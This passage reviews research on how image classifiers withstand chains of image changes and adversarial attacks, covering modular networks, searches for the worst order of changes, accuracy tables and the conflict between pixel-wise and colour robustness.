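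They report that training on two changes made accuracy more consistent across test sets. The spread, as a percentage of mean accuracy, was 2.9% after training on clean images, 1.8% after training on one change and 1.4% after two. Mean accuracy was slightly lower after training on two changes (87.4%) than after training on clean images (88.3%).

There is probably a problem with these accuracies. Each test set has 500 images, so accuracy should move in steps of 0.2%, but the published values move in steps of 0.02%. That would happen if the software marked each of the ten class outputs separately as right or wrong. Random guessing would then score 82% on average, because even a wrong guess gets eight of the ten outputs right. The most consistent ResNet-50 scored between 81.7% and 82.2% on all 69 sets, so it may have been guessing.

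In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six changes: contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation or a swirl. They then tested 160 of the 1,950 possible ordered combinations, made up of all 30 pairs and a sample of longer chains. The pairs included blur followed by impulse noise and the reverse.

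Training a network to represent an image the same way under each individual change brought only marginal gains on chains of changes. How closely the representations matched was also unrelated to the network's accuracy on the chains. A modular network, which has a separate layer to undo each change and applies the relevant layers in turn, did consistently better. However, someone has to specify which changes are present, and a camera in use doesn't supply that information.

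### Searching over settings and order

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) search for the worst chain of changes to hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and individual pixel values. They do not include blur. A gradient search sets the strength of each change. To choose the order, the attack keeps a table with one weight for each change at each position in the chain. It blends the changes according to these weights, adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and then converts them into a definite order.

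The table shows accuracy on ImageNet as the chain gets longer. The last network trained on composite attacks of the same kind.

| Changes in the chain | Ordinary training | Pixel-wise attack training | Composite attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The same and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
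| The same and pixel-wise changes | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

The ordinary network's drop to zero is weak evidence about combinations, since pixel-wise attacks alone usually reduce such networks' accuracy to almost zero. The other two columns are more useful. *CARBEN* (2022), a public demonstration and leaderboard for these attacks, lists 28.9% accuracy for the pixel-wise trained network under a standard set of pixel-wise attacks, and 20.9% for the composite-trained one. The full chain lowers both networks' accuracy more than either the pixel-wise attacks or the other five changes. These totals don't include the number of images that passed both separate tests but failed the chain, which would be direct evidence of the combination's effect.

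These results show that a pixel-wise ranking can mislead. The pixel-wise trained network is eight points better under pixel-wise attacks but about 30 points worse under the five other changes. Hsiung and colleagues compared rankings of ten leading CIFAR-10 models under pixel-wise and composite attacks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36 when the composite attack applied its changes in a random order and 0.38 when it searched for the order. The correlation between the two composite rankings was lower still, at 0.16. With only ten models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

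Searching for the order in which to apply the changes made the attack stronger than applying them in a random order. On CIFAR-10, with the five changes other than pixel-wise noise, the ordinary network's accuracy was 59.7% with a random order and 44.2% with a searched one. For a network trained on composite attacks, the figures were 69.9% and 66.0%.

Order matters partly because it affects which images the changes can produce. If brightness can rise by 0.2 and contrast scaling can multiply pixel values by 1.3, brightening first gives a total shift of up to 0.26, while brightening last keeps it to 0.2. Clipping adds further differences. But some of the gap between random and searched orders may come from the extra searching. To check this, a tester could try all 120 possible orders of five changes, or compare the search with the worst of several random orders.

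### Training one network for both

Recent papers disagree about whether a network can learn to handle pixel-wise and broader changes together. Xie, He and Fang argue in *TaFD* (2026) that the two goals conflict. To recognise an image, a classifier has to respond to some direction $u$ in the space of images. To ignore colour changes, it has to stop responding to the part of $u$ that lies along the colour directions and respond more strongly to the rest, which makes it more sensitive to small pixel-wise changes. If $u$ is at 60° to the colour directions, the response must be 15% stronger. The argument applies only to small changes, but it could also be made for blur by replacing the colour directions with those of a blur.

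On CIFAR-100, a training method called RAMP reached 25.5% accuracy under pixel-wise attacks but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Another method, MNG, had the opposite problem, scoring 4.7% under pixel-wise attacks and 30.3% under the colour attack. With a different network design, MNG scored 19.1% and 13.9%, so how much the two kinds of robustness conflict depends on the network. The method in *TaFD* predicts which type of attack an image has undergone, then sends the image to a specialised part of the network. It scored 13.6% and 37.4% on the first design. Xie and colleagues tested each attack separately, so images with both a colour shift and pixel noise remain untested, and they may not suit any of the specialised parts.

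*StyleAT* (2026) does train on the combination, for face recognition. It edits a face, then runs a short pixel-wise attack on the edited image. Adding the pixel-wise step did not reduce robustness to the paper's own face edits. Those edits differ from a uniform colour change, and neither paper tested blur, so it is still an open question whether blur and pixel noise conflict in training.
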